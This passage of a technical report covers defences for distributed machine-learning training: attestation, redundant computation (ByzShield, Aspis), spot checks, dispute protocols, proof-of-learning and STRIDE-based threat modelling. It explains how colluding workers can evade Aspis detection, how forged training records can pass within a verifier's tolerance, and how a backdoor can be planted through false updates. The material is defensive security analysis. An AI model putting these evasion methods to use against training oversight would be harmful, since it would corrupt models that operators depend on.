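The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents from a large cloud company. A remote tenant cannot plug anything into the provider's servers, and an employee would have to get past the data centre's guards and cameras to do so. The position is much less reasonable for training over the open internet, where participants keep the machines at home and can open them freely. Attestation is therefore weakest in this setting, where an operator has the least reason to trust the machines' owners. Hospitals in a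 federation have the same physical access to their own servers.

Chuang and colleagues report that some projects now also check where a machine is, or accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel suggests that platform owners prove which machines they control. These checks make the attack harder, but projects must again trust whoever runs the building, which many had adopted TEEs to avoid.

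The two software attacks concern the bank more directly, because a cloud provider controls its hosts' software. Fabricked misuses the part of an AMD processor that routes memory traffic. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that it worked every time and needed no code inside the victim's virtual machine. TDXRay infers information about a program from its use of shared parts of the processor, such as the cache. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), programs can prevent this by following the company's guidance, which requires memory accesses that don't depend on secret data. That is difficult for training software, which looks up different embeddings for different words.

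### Giving the same batch to three workers

Recomputation requires no special hardware. In its simplest form, $r$ workers process the same batch and the server uses the majority result. For example, if $r = 3$, the correct gradient is 1 and one worker sends −15, the server receives 1, 1 and −15 and uses 1. Recomputation also catches a worker that sends 0.9, because honest workers with the same batch should all get exactly 1. The median and other statistical filters would miss this error because they compare gradients from different data.

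If two of the three workers conspire, the server receives 1, −15 and −15 and uses −15, so the honest worker looks like the cheat. In general, a vote among $r$ workers can correct for at most $(r-1)/2$ attackers, so a platform needs five copies of every batch to be certain of correcting for two attackers, and seven for three.

Running three copies also takes three times as much computing, so nine workers in three groups process only as many examples per step as three workers would without repetition. This overhead is still smaller than the eightfold slowdown that researchers measured for GPU TEEs. However, repetition does not keep the data secret, and it exposes each record to three machines instead of one.

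If two of the nine workers, chosen at random, are malicious, the chance that they land in the same group is 2/8, or 25%. But an attacker who knows the groups and can choose which machines to break into will pick two from the same group and control a third of the results. The server can reduce this risk by shuffling the groups at every step, after the attacker has chosen its targets.

### ByzShield and Aspis

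Assigning batches to workers better limits what conspirators can achieve. In *ByzShield*, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) give an example with 15 workers and a batch split into 25 parts. Each worker processes five parts, and three workers process each part. The assignment is built from Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, so that any two workers share at most one part. Two conspirators can therefore outvote the honest worker on at most one of the 25 parts.

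*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) went further with a scheme called Aspis, which creates one part for every possible group of three workers. With 15 workers, that makes 455 parts. The table gives the share of false results when the attackers choose the most damaging machines. The first column covers training without repetition, and the others cover training with three copies of each part. The Aspis values come from the paper's formula, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\binom{2q}{3}$ false parts for $q$ attackers.

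| Attackers among 15 workers | No repetition | Fixed groups of three | ByzShield | Aspis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% | 13% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% | 40% |

Fixed groups never do better than no repetition, despite using three times as much computation. ByzShield does better than no repetition with up to five attackers and worse with six or seven. Its headline result, a 36% average reduction in false gradients, is relative to fixed groups, and the reduction ranges from 80% with two attackers to 7% with seven.

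ByzShield and Aspis both take the median of the winning results, so a small share of false results does limited harm. On CIFAR-10, with 25 workers and five copies of each part, ByzShield was about 20% more accurate than its competitors under Baruch and colleagues' attack, which keeps false gradients within the normal spread. In a similar test with 15 workers and three copies, Aspis was at least 35% more accurate than two median-based competitors.

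To identify attackers, the Aspis server also records which pairs of workers agree on every part they share. Honest workers all agree with one another, so if three of seven workers are attackers, at least four workers form a group in full agreement. If attackers falsify everything independently, they disagree with every honest worker, and the server can exclude them.

Colluding attackers can avoid this. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 send matching false results, but only on parts where they can disagree with 4, 5 and 6 without disagreeing with 7. The server then finds two groups of four whose members all agree: 1, 2, 3 and 7, and 4, 5, 6 and 7. It cannot determine which group is honest, so it goes back to majority votes and the median. The limits in the table still hold.

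Each worker processes 91 of the 455 parts and has to send a separate gradient for each, compared with five gradients in ByzShield and one in ordinary training. For a model with 2.7 million four-byte parameters, each worker sends almost a gigabyte at every step. The batch size must also be a multiple of 455, and large batches can make the finished model less accurate. In the tests, Aspis lost much of its advantage against weaker attacks, which Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute to the batch size.

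Aspis+, a lighter version of Aspis, splits the work into only 35 parts for 15 workers and changes which workers get which parts at every step. In a test, it found all the attackers within five steps. However, those attackers were chosen at random, stayed the same for a while, and did not plan their disagreements to avoid detection.

Both papers assume an honest parameter server that holds the whole dataset and can give any part to any worker. Neither scheme suits federated learning between hospitals, where only the hospital that did the work has the records needed to repeat it. Repeating the work also cannot detect poisoned records.

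### Spot checks

An operator who cannot afford three copies can repeat a random selection of steps on a machine it trusts. If it checks each step with probability $p$ and a worker falsifies $k$ steps, the chance of catching at least one false step is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the operator recomputes each step with probability $p = 0.01$, checking adds about 1% to the computation. A free-rider who fakes 300 steps escapes detection with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, but a worker that falsifies a single step is caught only 1% of the time. Spot checks are therefore useful against people who want payment without work, but much less so against an attacker who needs to falsify only one step, as in model replacement.

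A deposit can make faking unprofitable. Suppose a participant saves 10 cents for each step it skips. With $p = 0.01$, it submits about 100 false steps on average before a check catches it, saving about $10. If the operator checks promptly and keeps a deposit of more than $10, the participant loses money on average. This does not deter someone who is willing to lose a deposit of that size to sabotage the model.

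The worker must not know in advance which steps the operator will check. It should send a hash of its result before the operator announces its choice, so that it cannot change the result afterwards. The operator has to keep the weights and the batch number for each step until it has finished checking. If the operator finds a false gradient after the servers have used it, the operator has to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the steps since then.

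### Finding the first false step

In a dispute protocol, two providers run the same job and a referee compares their results. Each provider hashes the model's state after every step. If the final hashes match, the referee accepts the result without further checks. Otherwise, the referee looks for the first step where their hashes differ.

Suppose two nodes' hashes match at the start of a 16-step job and differ at the end. The referee asks for the hashes after step 8, which match, so the error came later. It then checks steps 12 and 10, where the hashes differ, and step 9, where they match, so step 10 is the first in dispute. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so a job with a million steps needs about 20 comparisons.

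Gensyn's Verde then repeats the search inside the disputed step. A training step consists of many smaller operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the referee finds the first one whose output differs. It recomputes only that operation and rejects the provider that got it wrong, so a referee with an ordinary computer could settle a dispute about a job that needed many GPUs.

The providers still do all the work twice, and at least one of them must be honest. Some protocols avoid the second run by accepting one provider's result unless somebody challenges it within a set time, but someone must then have a reason to repeat the work and look for errors.

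### Why honest machines disagree

Majority votes and dispute protocols work only if honest machines produce identical numbers, and GPUs often do not. Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

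A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of processing units, and the order in which it adds their results depends on the GPU model and software version. Some operations add results in whatever order they arrive, so even two runs on the same machine can give different answers. The differences are tiny at first but tend to grow as training continues, because each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

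This would break a dispute protocol, because two honest providers with different GPUs would disagree at the first step, and the referee would reject whichever one's hardware did not match its own. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure that all honest workers returned the same gradient in their tests, but those tests ran on identical cloud machines, whereas volunteers on the open internet own many different GPUs.

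Verde's developers solve the problem with their own versions of common operations, which always add numbers in the same order. These can run more slowly, because the fastest order differs from one GPU to another. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes another method, in which the worker computes with extra digits, rounds the results of each operation, and records which way it rounded in close cases. If the worker gets 0.4999 and rounds down to 0, a checker that gets 0.5001 uses the record to round down too, instead of up to 1. Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training exactly across different types of GPU, though with models of at most 117 million parameters.

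### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

The checker could instead accept small differences, as Jia, Yaghini and colleagues did in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Their scheme is meant to let someone prove that they trained a model themselves. During training, the prover saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier picks some intervals, usually those where the weights changed most, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and accepts the proof if the results are close enough to the saved weights.

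The developers of proof-of-learning expected that forging a training record would take at least as much work as training the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), where they altered the training data so that invented sets of weights passed the check. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the original developers, then described forgeries that took less work.

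One of these forgeries exploits the tolerance. Suppose a thief has stolen a model whose only weight is 3, and the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.01. The thief claims to have started at 0 and invents 600 steps of 0.005 each, with a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats the step from 1.000, the weight hardly moves, so the result is within 0.01 of the claimed 1.005. All the other steps pass for the same reason. A verifier could reject suspiciously low learning rates, but Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably secure version of the scheme without a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

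A worker on the example platform has much less freedom than this thief. The servers supply the weights at every step, and the scheduler fixes the data and the learning rate, so the worker cannot invent a training history, but it can still add a small error to each gradient. If the checker tolerates an error of 0.01 per parameter, a malicious worker can at every step push each parameter by almost that much in a direction of its choice and still pass every check.

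## A STRIDE analysis of the example platform, from diagram to ranked list

An operator who knows how individual attacks work still needs to check whether the list of attacks is complete and decide which ones to deal with first. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman et al., 2020) describes threat modelling as four questions, which it takes from the security specialist Adam Shostack. A team asks what it is building, what could go wrong, how it will respond, and whether it has done the job well enough. The data-flow diagram of the example platform answers the first question. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced at Microsoft, is a way to answer the second.

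### Counting the cases

The platform has 67 elements: 11 processes, 53 flows, 2 data stores and 1 user. Checking each of them for all six kinds of threat would mean 402 cases. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, give a shorter rule, which analysts call STRIDE per element:

- For a process, the analyst checks all six categories.
- For a data flow or a data store, the analyst checks tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.
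- For an outside party, such as the user, the analyst checks spoofing and repudiation.

The analyst checks the worker and the server, which have permissions, for elevation of privilege, but does not check the gradient flow between them because a flow has no permissions to exceed.

The table applies the rule to a single training host, to the example platform, and to the platform after grouping similar elements.

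| Kind of element | Categories | One training host | Example platform | After grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | 6 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 11 × 6 = 66 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| Flows | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 53 × 3 = 159 | 6 × 3 = 18 |
| Stores | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Outside parties | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Total | | 23 | 233 | 44 |

With $n$ workers and $s$ servers, the number of cases before grouping is

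$$6(1+n+s) + 3\,[2(n+1)(s+1)-1] + 6 + 2 = 6(1+n+s) + 6(n+1)(s+1) + 5$$

For 100 workers and 10 servers this gives 7,337 threats, too many to check one by one. Hernan and colleagues let the analyst treat similar elements as one if they use the same technology and lie inside the same trust boundary. In a cluster run by one firm, this leaves three kinds of process (scheduler, worker and server) and six kinds of flow. The grouped total is 44 threats, regardless of the number of workers.

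Grouping saves much less work when eight hospitals each own a worker and its data. The hospitals' workers are inside different trust boundaries, so the analyst should not assume that they have the same weaknesses. The platform now has nine stores and 254 cases, and grouping reduces the number of cases only to 194.

There are other versions of the rule. A 2014 table by Shostack, reproduced by Rose-Hulman, a US engineering college, has a question mark under repudiation for data stores, presumably because some stores hold logs, and an attacker who deletes a log can deny what it recorded. In another version, STRIDE per interaction, the analyst examines each flow together with the elements at its two ends. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared it with STRIDE per element. Teams that worked per interaction did somewhat better, but *Usefulness of data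 flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports that the difference in productivity and precision was not statistically significant.

### From a case to a specific threat

To find the specific threats within a case such as "tampering with a push", analysts can use threat trees, which are prepared lists of the ways each kind of threat can happen. Hernan and colleagues analysed a system that collects sales figures, and missed a simple attack until they used a threat tree, which prompted them to check whether the messages had timestamps or counters. Without a defence of this kind, a salesperson could submit the same sales twice.

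The same question is useful for pushes. In the example with workers A, B and C, the first step moved $w$ from 1 to 1.3. At 1.3, the honest gradients are −1.7, −4.8 and −0.7, with a mean of −2.4. If an attacker replaces B's message with a copy of B's earlier −6, the mean becomes −2.8 and the step is 17% too long. The copy has a valid signature because B signed the original. To prevent this, each worker can include the step number in the message it signs, and the server can reject any message with the wrong number.

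The table below lists twelve of the 44 grouped cases, chosen because they cover every kind of process and both stores.

| Element | Category | Threat | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Spoofing | A stranger submits a job | A personal login for each user | Stolen logins |
| User | Repudiation | An engineer denies changing the learning rate | A log that jobs cannot edit | The log identifies an account, not a person |
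| Scheduler | Elevation of privilege | A user's job takes over the cluster | Isolated jobs without administrator rights | Flaws in the isolation software |
| Scheduler to nodes | Tampering | Every node loads an altered image | Signed images and pinned libraries | An intruder on the system that signs images |
| Worker | Spoofing | An outsider claims a worker's rank | Certificates tied to ranks | A compromised worker with a valid certificate |
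| Worker | Tampering | An intruder sends false updates | A robust aggregation rule and spot checks | Small errors within the honest spread |
| Worker | Denial of service | A worker stalls every step | A time limit and backup workers | Replies just inside the limit |
| Server | Elevation of privilege | A worker's message runs code on the server | Accepting only numbers and a few fixed commands | Flaws in the code that reads the numbers |
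| Server | Information disclosure | The operator reconstructs training records | Secure aggregation | Leaks from the sum when few clients take part |
| Push | Tampering | An attacker alters or replays an update | Authenticated messages with step numbers | An intruder who controls the worker itself |
| Dataset store | Tampering | An intruder changes training records | Restricted write access and stored hashes | Records that were false when they arrived |
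| Checkpoint store | Denial of service | Ransomware encrypts the saved weights | No permission to overwrite, and offline copies | The work done since the last safe copy |

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* argues that the threats to an element do not change over time, as long as the diagram is accurate and the design stays the same. An operator who adds a ninth worker can therefore keep this table. Moving the workers to rented machines changes the design because it adds the provider as a party, so the operator should go through the cases again.

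### STRIDE-AI, which starts from machine-learning assets

A diagram made of processes and arrows says little about machine learning. Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, proposed a version of the method that starts from assets instead. The analyst works as follows:

1. List the assets at each stage of a model's life, such as raw data, labelled data, validation data and the model's outputs.
2. Describe how each asset could fail. For example, labelled data fail if someone changes enough of the labels.
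3. Decide which security property the failure would violate. Each property corresponds to one STRIDE category, so this gives the threat.
4. Ask the system's developers under what conditions the threat could occur, and draw these conditions as a tree.

Mauri and Damiani also redefine the security properties for models. Under their definition, a model is available only if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise. A poisoned model that promptly answers every request with nonsense is therefore unavailable, although an ordinary uptime monitor would show no problem.

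Their published case is a system that predicts equipment failures for Light-source, a European renewable energy company. Sensors at power stations send measurements to a local device called a data logger, which signs them. The company's own computers then remove identifying details where necessary and label the training data. The labelled data go to a separate platform, TOREADOR, which trains the model.

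Mauri and Damiani examine the stream of training data in detail. Their lookup table links labelled data to authenticity and integrity, so the threats are spoofing and tampering. Spoofing here means posing as TOREADOR to the company, or as the company to TOREADOR. Their tree for tampering has two main branches, in which an attacker either injects false measurements or changes the labels on real ones. They delete the first branch because the data loggers sign the measurements, but keep the second because the company adds the labels after the measurements are signed.

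The same problem would apply to the bank if its payment terminals signed each transaction but its staff marked the fraudulent ones later. The signatures would not protect those fraud labels, so an attacker could relabel fraud as normal business without changing a signed record.

Mauri and Damiani then ranked the two threats with DREAD, a scoring method that rates each threat from 1 to 10 on five scales and averages the results.

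| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |

Both count as medium risks.

For the example platform, STRIDE-AI is useful mainly because it draws attention to assets missing from the diagram. One of these is the validation data, which developers use to decide when to stop training. Mauri and Damiani warn that even a single altered validation record may create a false rise in the error and end training too early. The diagram has one store for all the data, so an analyst using ordinary STRIDE might protect the training records carefully without considering the validation records separately.

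The method also has gaps when applied to distributed training. Mauri and Damiani's seven kinds of data asset do not include updates, so the analyst has to add them. Updates need authenticity and integrity, because false updates change the model, and confidentiality, because updates can reveal records. The lookup table also leaves out confidentiality for labelled data. If the bank followed the table literally, it would not consider that someone might steal its labelled customer records. Mauri and Damiani illustrate the method with one case and do not compare its results with those of ordinary STRIDE, so it is hard to say how much the method improves an analysis on average.

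### What LINDDUN, attack trees, ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy add

LINDDUN is a checklist for privacy that analysts can apply to the same diagram. Its name comes from linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. Only disclosure has a direct counterpart in STRIDE. In a hospital federation, the other categories suggest questions such as these:

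- Linkability: can the coordinator connect one hospital's updates from different months and see that its patients have changed?
- Detectability: can someone tell that a hospital treats a rare disease because its worker requests the embedding for that disease?
- Unawareness: do patients know that the hospital uses their records for training?
- Non-compliance: does a regulator count the shared weights as personal data?

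The last question stopped the Swedish pilot on heart failure from expanding, although no attacker was involved. LINDDUN also treats proof of who did what, which is a protection in STRIDE, as a threat, because a signed log that exposes a cheating hospital may also show which hospital contributed data about a sensitive condition. A federation has to decide who may read that log.

*STRIDESEA* (Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues, 2025) describes a full LINDDUN analysis as complex and slow, and notes that it covers only privacy. Such an analysis seems worth the effort for the hospitals, but less so for a firm that trains on public text.

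An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works backwards. Some branches are alternatives, and others require several conditions at once. A small tree for planting a backdoor in the example platform's model might look like this:

- Submit a malicious job, using a stolen login.
- Edit a checkpoint. This requires write access to the store, no hash check, and an interruption after which the job reloads the checkpoint.
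- Send false updates. If the servers use the mean, this requires one worker. If they use the median, four workers are enough to take away the honest majority. The attacker can break into them separately or compromise a library that all eight share.

The analyst can use the tree to compare routes of attack. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each worker, independently of the others, and a 1% chance of compromising the shared library. The chance of breaking into at least four of the eight workers is about 0.04%, so an attack through the library is about 27 times as likely to succeed. Under these assumptions, an operator who has already adopted the median should next spend money on checking libraries, and much less on hardening individual workers.

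Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) used trees for this reason in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*. They had already applied STRIDE per element to a medical assistant built on a language model, but found threats listed by component too vague to rate. So they drew trees for three attacker goals: interfering with treatment, leaking health records and making the system unavailable. Their trees do not transfer directly to a training cluster because their system mostly uses a finished model, although they also considered fine-tuning.

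To find possible steps for the trees, Nagaraja and Bahsi used MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. They added ordinary cyberattacks and entries from a list of common risks for language-model applications. ATLAS is useful in a similar way on a training platform, where an analyst who has used STRIDE to identify tampering with the dataset store as a threat can look in ATLAS for how attackers have done this kind of thing. ATLAS also contains case studies, which MITRE marks as either real incidents or exercises.

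*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition of a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. STRIDE does not classify attacks by capabilities or knowledge. It puts a customer who supplies false records and an intruder on a worker both under tampering, although the intruder can see the weights and is much better placed to plan an attack.

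An operator does not need all of these. Marchal and colleagues complained in 2022 that security frameworks for machine learning were not very consistent with one another and required a lot of specialist knowledge. A reasonable combination for a small team is probably STRIDE for the overall list and attack trees for the two or three worst outcomes, plus LINDDUN when the records concern people.

### Threats that a list of elements does not show

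Hernan and colleagues admit a basic limitation of their method. Showing that each component is safe from spoofing does not prove that the whole system is. In their experience, threats often appear only when engineers join systems together, because one system then breaks an assumption that the other relied on.

Collusion is the clearest example in distributed training. After grouping, tampering by a worker has a single entry, which doesn't show how many workers an attacker needs. Listing every group of workers is impractical, because eight workers can form 247 groups of two or more. It is easier to go through the controls and work out who would have to collude to defeat each one.

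| Control | A group that can defeat it |
|---|---|
| Median of eight workers' updates | 4 workers |
| Krum, set for two attackers | 3 workers |
| Three workers process each batch | 2 workers with the same batch |
| Four complete copies of the parameter server | 2 servers |
| Secure aggregation among eight clients | The 7 other clients |
| Partial sums in a ring all-reduce | The 2 neighbours of a worker |

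The ring is a particularly good test of the method. Each neighbour sends and receives exactly the messages it should, and neither alone learns the third worker's full gradient, so an analyst who checked each worker and flow separately could reasonably conclude that the gradient was safe.

Controls can also interfere with each other. For example, the table of threats lists both secure aggregation and a robust rule as recommended controls, but secure aggregation hides the individual updates that the robust rule needs. An analyst can find such conflicts by checking, for each pair of chosen controls, whether one removes something the other needs. Twelve controls make 66 pairs, which is manageable.

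*TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat-modelling methods before proposing a new one, also objects that the STRIDE categories do not capture who the attacker is or whether the action was authorised. This matters for poisoned updates because a hospital is authorised to send updates, and the coordinator cannot forbid it to send unusual ones. If the coordinator draws the hospitals as outside parties, as Hernan and colleagues recommend for anything beyond a trust boundary, the rule lists only spoofing and repudiation as threats to consider, and a false update from a genuine hospital is neither.

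An experienced analyst would probably record the threat anyway, as tampering with the model on the server. Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying too much about which category a threat belongs to. This is sensible advice, but it means that analysts will find the most studied attack on federated learning only if they already know about it.

*TRACE* also points out that the results depend on the quality of the diagram. The example platform illustrates this. Hernan and colleagues say that every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. In the 53-flow diagram, nobody writes to the dataset store and nobody reads the checkpoints, except in the variant that includes reloading. Correcting this means adding the data's suppliers, a program that loads their records, the people who receive the finished model, and a program that exports it. These two outside parties,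 two processes and four flows add

$$2 \times 2 + 2 \times 6 + 4 \times 3 = 28$$

cases, which raises the total from 233 to 261 and the grouped total from 44 to 72. The new cases include a supplier who sends false records and a thief who copies the exported model, both of which are more important than many of the original 233.

Trust boundaries cause a similar problem. Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed that flows within a boundary were secure. On a cluster run by one firm, that assumption would leave only one of the 53 flows to examine. The approach of Hernan and colleagues seems better here. They recommend spending most of the effort on flows that cross a boundary but still examining the others, because somebody may have drawn the boundary in the wrong place or may move a component later.

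*Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* notes that these diagrams are better suited to finding design problems than mistakes in the code. No diagram would have shown that two browsers let a web page change the header Ray used to recognise browsers.

### How complete and repeatable the results are

The most detailed evidence comes from *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, in which Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams used threat trees to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers, and two experts checked their reports.

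On average, the teams found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. About 81% of the threats they reported were correct (the precision), but they found only 36% of the threats the experts considered applicable (the recall). In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with logins and access rules, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 31%. Denial of service had the most overlooked threats, and repudiation had about as many incorrect threats as correct ones.

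The results also varied greatly between teams that analysed the same part of the system:

| Part of the system | Correct threats found by each team | Threats overlooked by each team |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists and managers | 18, 13, 16, 8 | 44, 47, 44, 52 |
| Consumers and advertisers | 15, 38, 53 | 45, 22, 2 |
| Whole system | 15, 22, 13 | 45, 38, 48 |

For consumers and advertisers, one team found 96% of the applicable threats and another found 25%. Teams that spent more time did not find more threats. These results give little reason to treat any single STRIDE analysis as complete, particularly since the students did not seem to realise how much they had missed.

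The participants were students with no practical experience of STRIDE, and Scandariato and colleagues say the results might not apply to professionals, although they cite studies in which students did about as well as professionals on certain other tasks. The study also counted every overlooked threat equally, regardless of severity. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an industrial case study in which participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who ranked threats at the end. Those who ranked at the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. Neither group found high-priority threats faster than the other, and Jawad and colleagues note that the risk-first method is less systematic.

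An incomplete analysis can still be useful. In the third year of the student study, the teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, they mostly assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards, they asked for strong passwords, sessions that expire, protection for passwords on the network, and proof of the system's identity to its customers. Scandariato and colleagues treat this as a preliminary observation because only four teams took part. Hernan and colleagues report that nearly every Microsoft team that used STRIDE found a design problem that might otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer. Their claim deserves some caution because they work for the company that developed the method and give no figures.

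The students took about 33 minutes per correct threat. At that rate, finding one threat per case would take an analyst about 24 hours for the platform's 44 grouped cases and 129 hours for all 233. These estimates are rough because some cases contain several threats and others none.

Because the teams differed so much, an operator would benefit from having two teams work separately and comparing their lists. The operator can use the overlap to estimate roughly how many threats both teams missed. If one team finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different threats, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious threats, which makes the overlap too large.

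### Ranking five threats for three deployments

STRIDE lists threats but does not rank them. Nagaraja and Bahsi rank threats by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. On their scale, a likelihood of 1 means the attack needs an insider or rare conditions, 3 means it is feasible with moderate effort or a configuration mistake, and 5 means it is trivial or has been seen in the field. When several routes lead to the same harm, they rate the most plausible one.

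Their impact scale measures harm to patients, so a training platform needs a different one. In the scale used below, 1 means a short delay and 2 means a small loss that is easy to repair. A 3 means serious but recoverable harm to one party. A 4 means a backdoored model, many exposed records or the loss of the dataset, and a 5 means the attacker controls the whole platform or gets nearly all the data.

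The scores are judgements, and they depend on the following assumptions:

- The private cluster is on an isolated network, and anyone on that network can submit jobs.
- The rented cluster accepts jobs over the internet from users who log in. It shares hosts with other tenants, separated only by containers. The data stores are in the firm's own building.
- The eight hospitals know one another and use certificates. The coordinator averages their updates and can see each one. Each hospital chooses its own libraries, whereas both clusters use pinned ones.

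| Threat | Private cluster | Rented cluster | Hospital federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider submits a malicious job | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Ransomware destroys data and checkpoints | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| A malicious library runs on the workers | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Whoever runs or shares the machines reads the data | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
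| A worker sends false updates | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

The malicious job ranks first on both clusters because it gives the attacker every node at once. On the rented cluster, reading the data moves up to second, since one flaw in the container software could expose a worker's memory to another tenant.

In the federation, false updates move from last place to first because an attacker can choose the weakest of eight hospital networks, and the coordinator cannot compare an update with the records behind it. Ransomware moves to last place because the other seven hospitals can continue if one loses its data. Its impact score of 2 is for the federation as a whole and would be too low for the affected hospital alone.

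These rankings suggest different first steps. The private cluster needs a login for job submission, even though its network is isolated. The firm with rented machines should also stop sharing hosts. The federation should start by limiting the size of each update, because this takes little computation and does not exclude hospitals with unusual patients, as Krum may.

### What the scores can support

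Most criticism of scoring has been about DREAD. *TRACE* reports that it fell out of use because the scores were subjective. Mauri and Damiani agree that it can give inconsistent results and say it is no longer recommended as the only method, though people still use it for a quick first assessment. Jawad and colleagues add that the analyst has to make new assumptions about every threat, which takes a long time.

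A small change in one rating can change the Light-source results. Tampering scored 4.4 and spoofing 4.0, but if a second analyst rated the damage from tampering at 5 instead of 7, both would score 4.0.

Averaging can also rank a severe threat too low. Suppose a threat would destroy the company, so it scores 10 for damage, but it scores 1 on the other four scales. Its average is 14 / 5 = 2.8, below both medium risks in the Light-source case.

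Multiplying likelihood by impact avoids this problem but has its own. The ratings only give an order, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. Suppose a likelihood of 1 means once in a thousand years and 5 means once a year, while an impact of 1 costs $1,000 and 5 costs $10 million. A rare disaster and a yearly nuisance then both score 5, although the expected loss is $10,000 a year from the disaster and $1,000 from the nuisance.

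The likelihood scale also fits insider attacks poorly. An attack that needs an insider gets a likelihood of 1 by definition, which is why reading the data scores only 5 on the private cluster. A firm with hundreds of engineers who can all open the dataset store should probably use a higher likelihood.

Jawad and colleagues describe FAIR as a more objective alternative. It breaks risk down into measurable factors and expresses it in money. FAIR works well when an operator knows how often something happens and what it costs. An operator can estimate the cost of repeating lost training quite accurately. But nobody has good figures for how often intruders send false updates, so a dollar figure for that risk would still rest on a guess.

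The best argument for simple scores is that people have to set priorities somehow, and written scores let others see and dispute the reasons. It also helps to check which conclusions hold when a score changes by one. On the private cluster, lowering the likelihood of a malicious job by one gives 10, which puts it behind ransomware. A malicious job still ranks well ahead of false updates if either of its scores falls by one, even if one of theirs also rises by one. The table therefore supports ranking false updates below malicious jobs on that cluster, but not the exact order of the top three. In the federation, raising the likelihood of reading the data by one would tie it with false updates for first place.

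### Threats seen in the field and threats shown in experiments

The evidence behind the five threats also differs in kind.

| Threat | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|
| Malicious job | Two campaigns against exposed Ray clusters |
| Malicious library | The false PyTorch component of December 2022 |
| Ransomware | An attack in July 2026 with software that targets model files, though not on a training cluster |
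| Reading the data | Researchers' demonstrations of container escapes and gradient inversion |
| False updates | Experiments, mostly on small models |

Most of the threats that attackers have carried out are ordinary computer crime. They require no knowledge of machine learning and make money quickly through stolen computing time, stolen passwords or ransom. Machine-learning researchers have given far more attention to false updates and gradient inversion, but an attacker who can already run code on a worker usually has easier ways to profit. This is a good reason to fix a private cluster's logins, libraries and backups before choosing an aggregation rule.

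The lack of known incidents is weaker evidence that attacks are unlikely in the case of the federation. A victim can notice an encrypted checkpoint immediately, and a mining program eventually raises the electricity bill. A backdoor gives no such sign, and a coordinator can copy updates and later reconstruct records from them without leaving a trace at the hospitals. Such attacks could have happened without anyone reporting them. A likelihood scale that rates attacks seen in the field highest therefore tends to underrate those that are hardest to detect.
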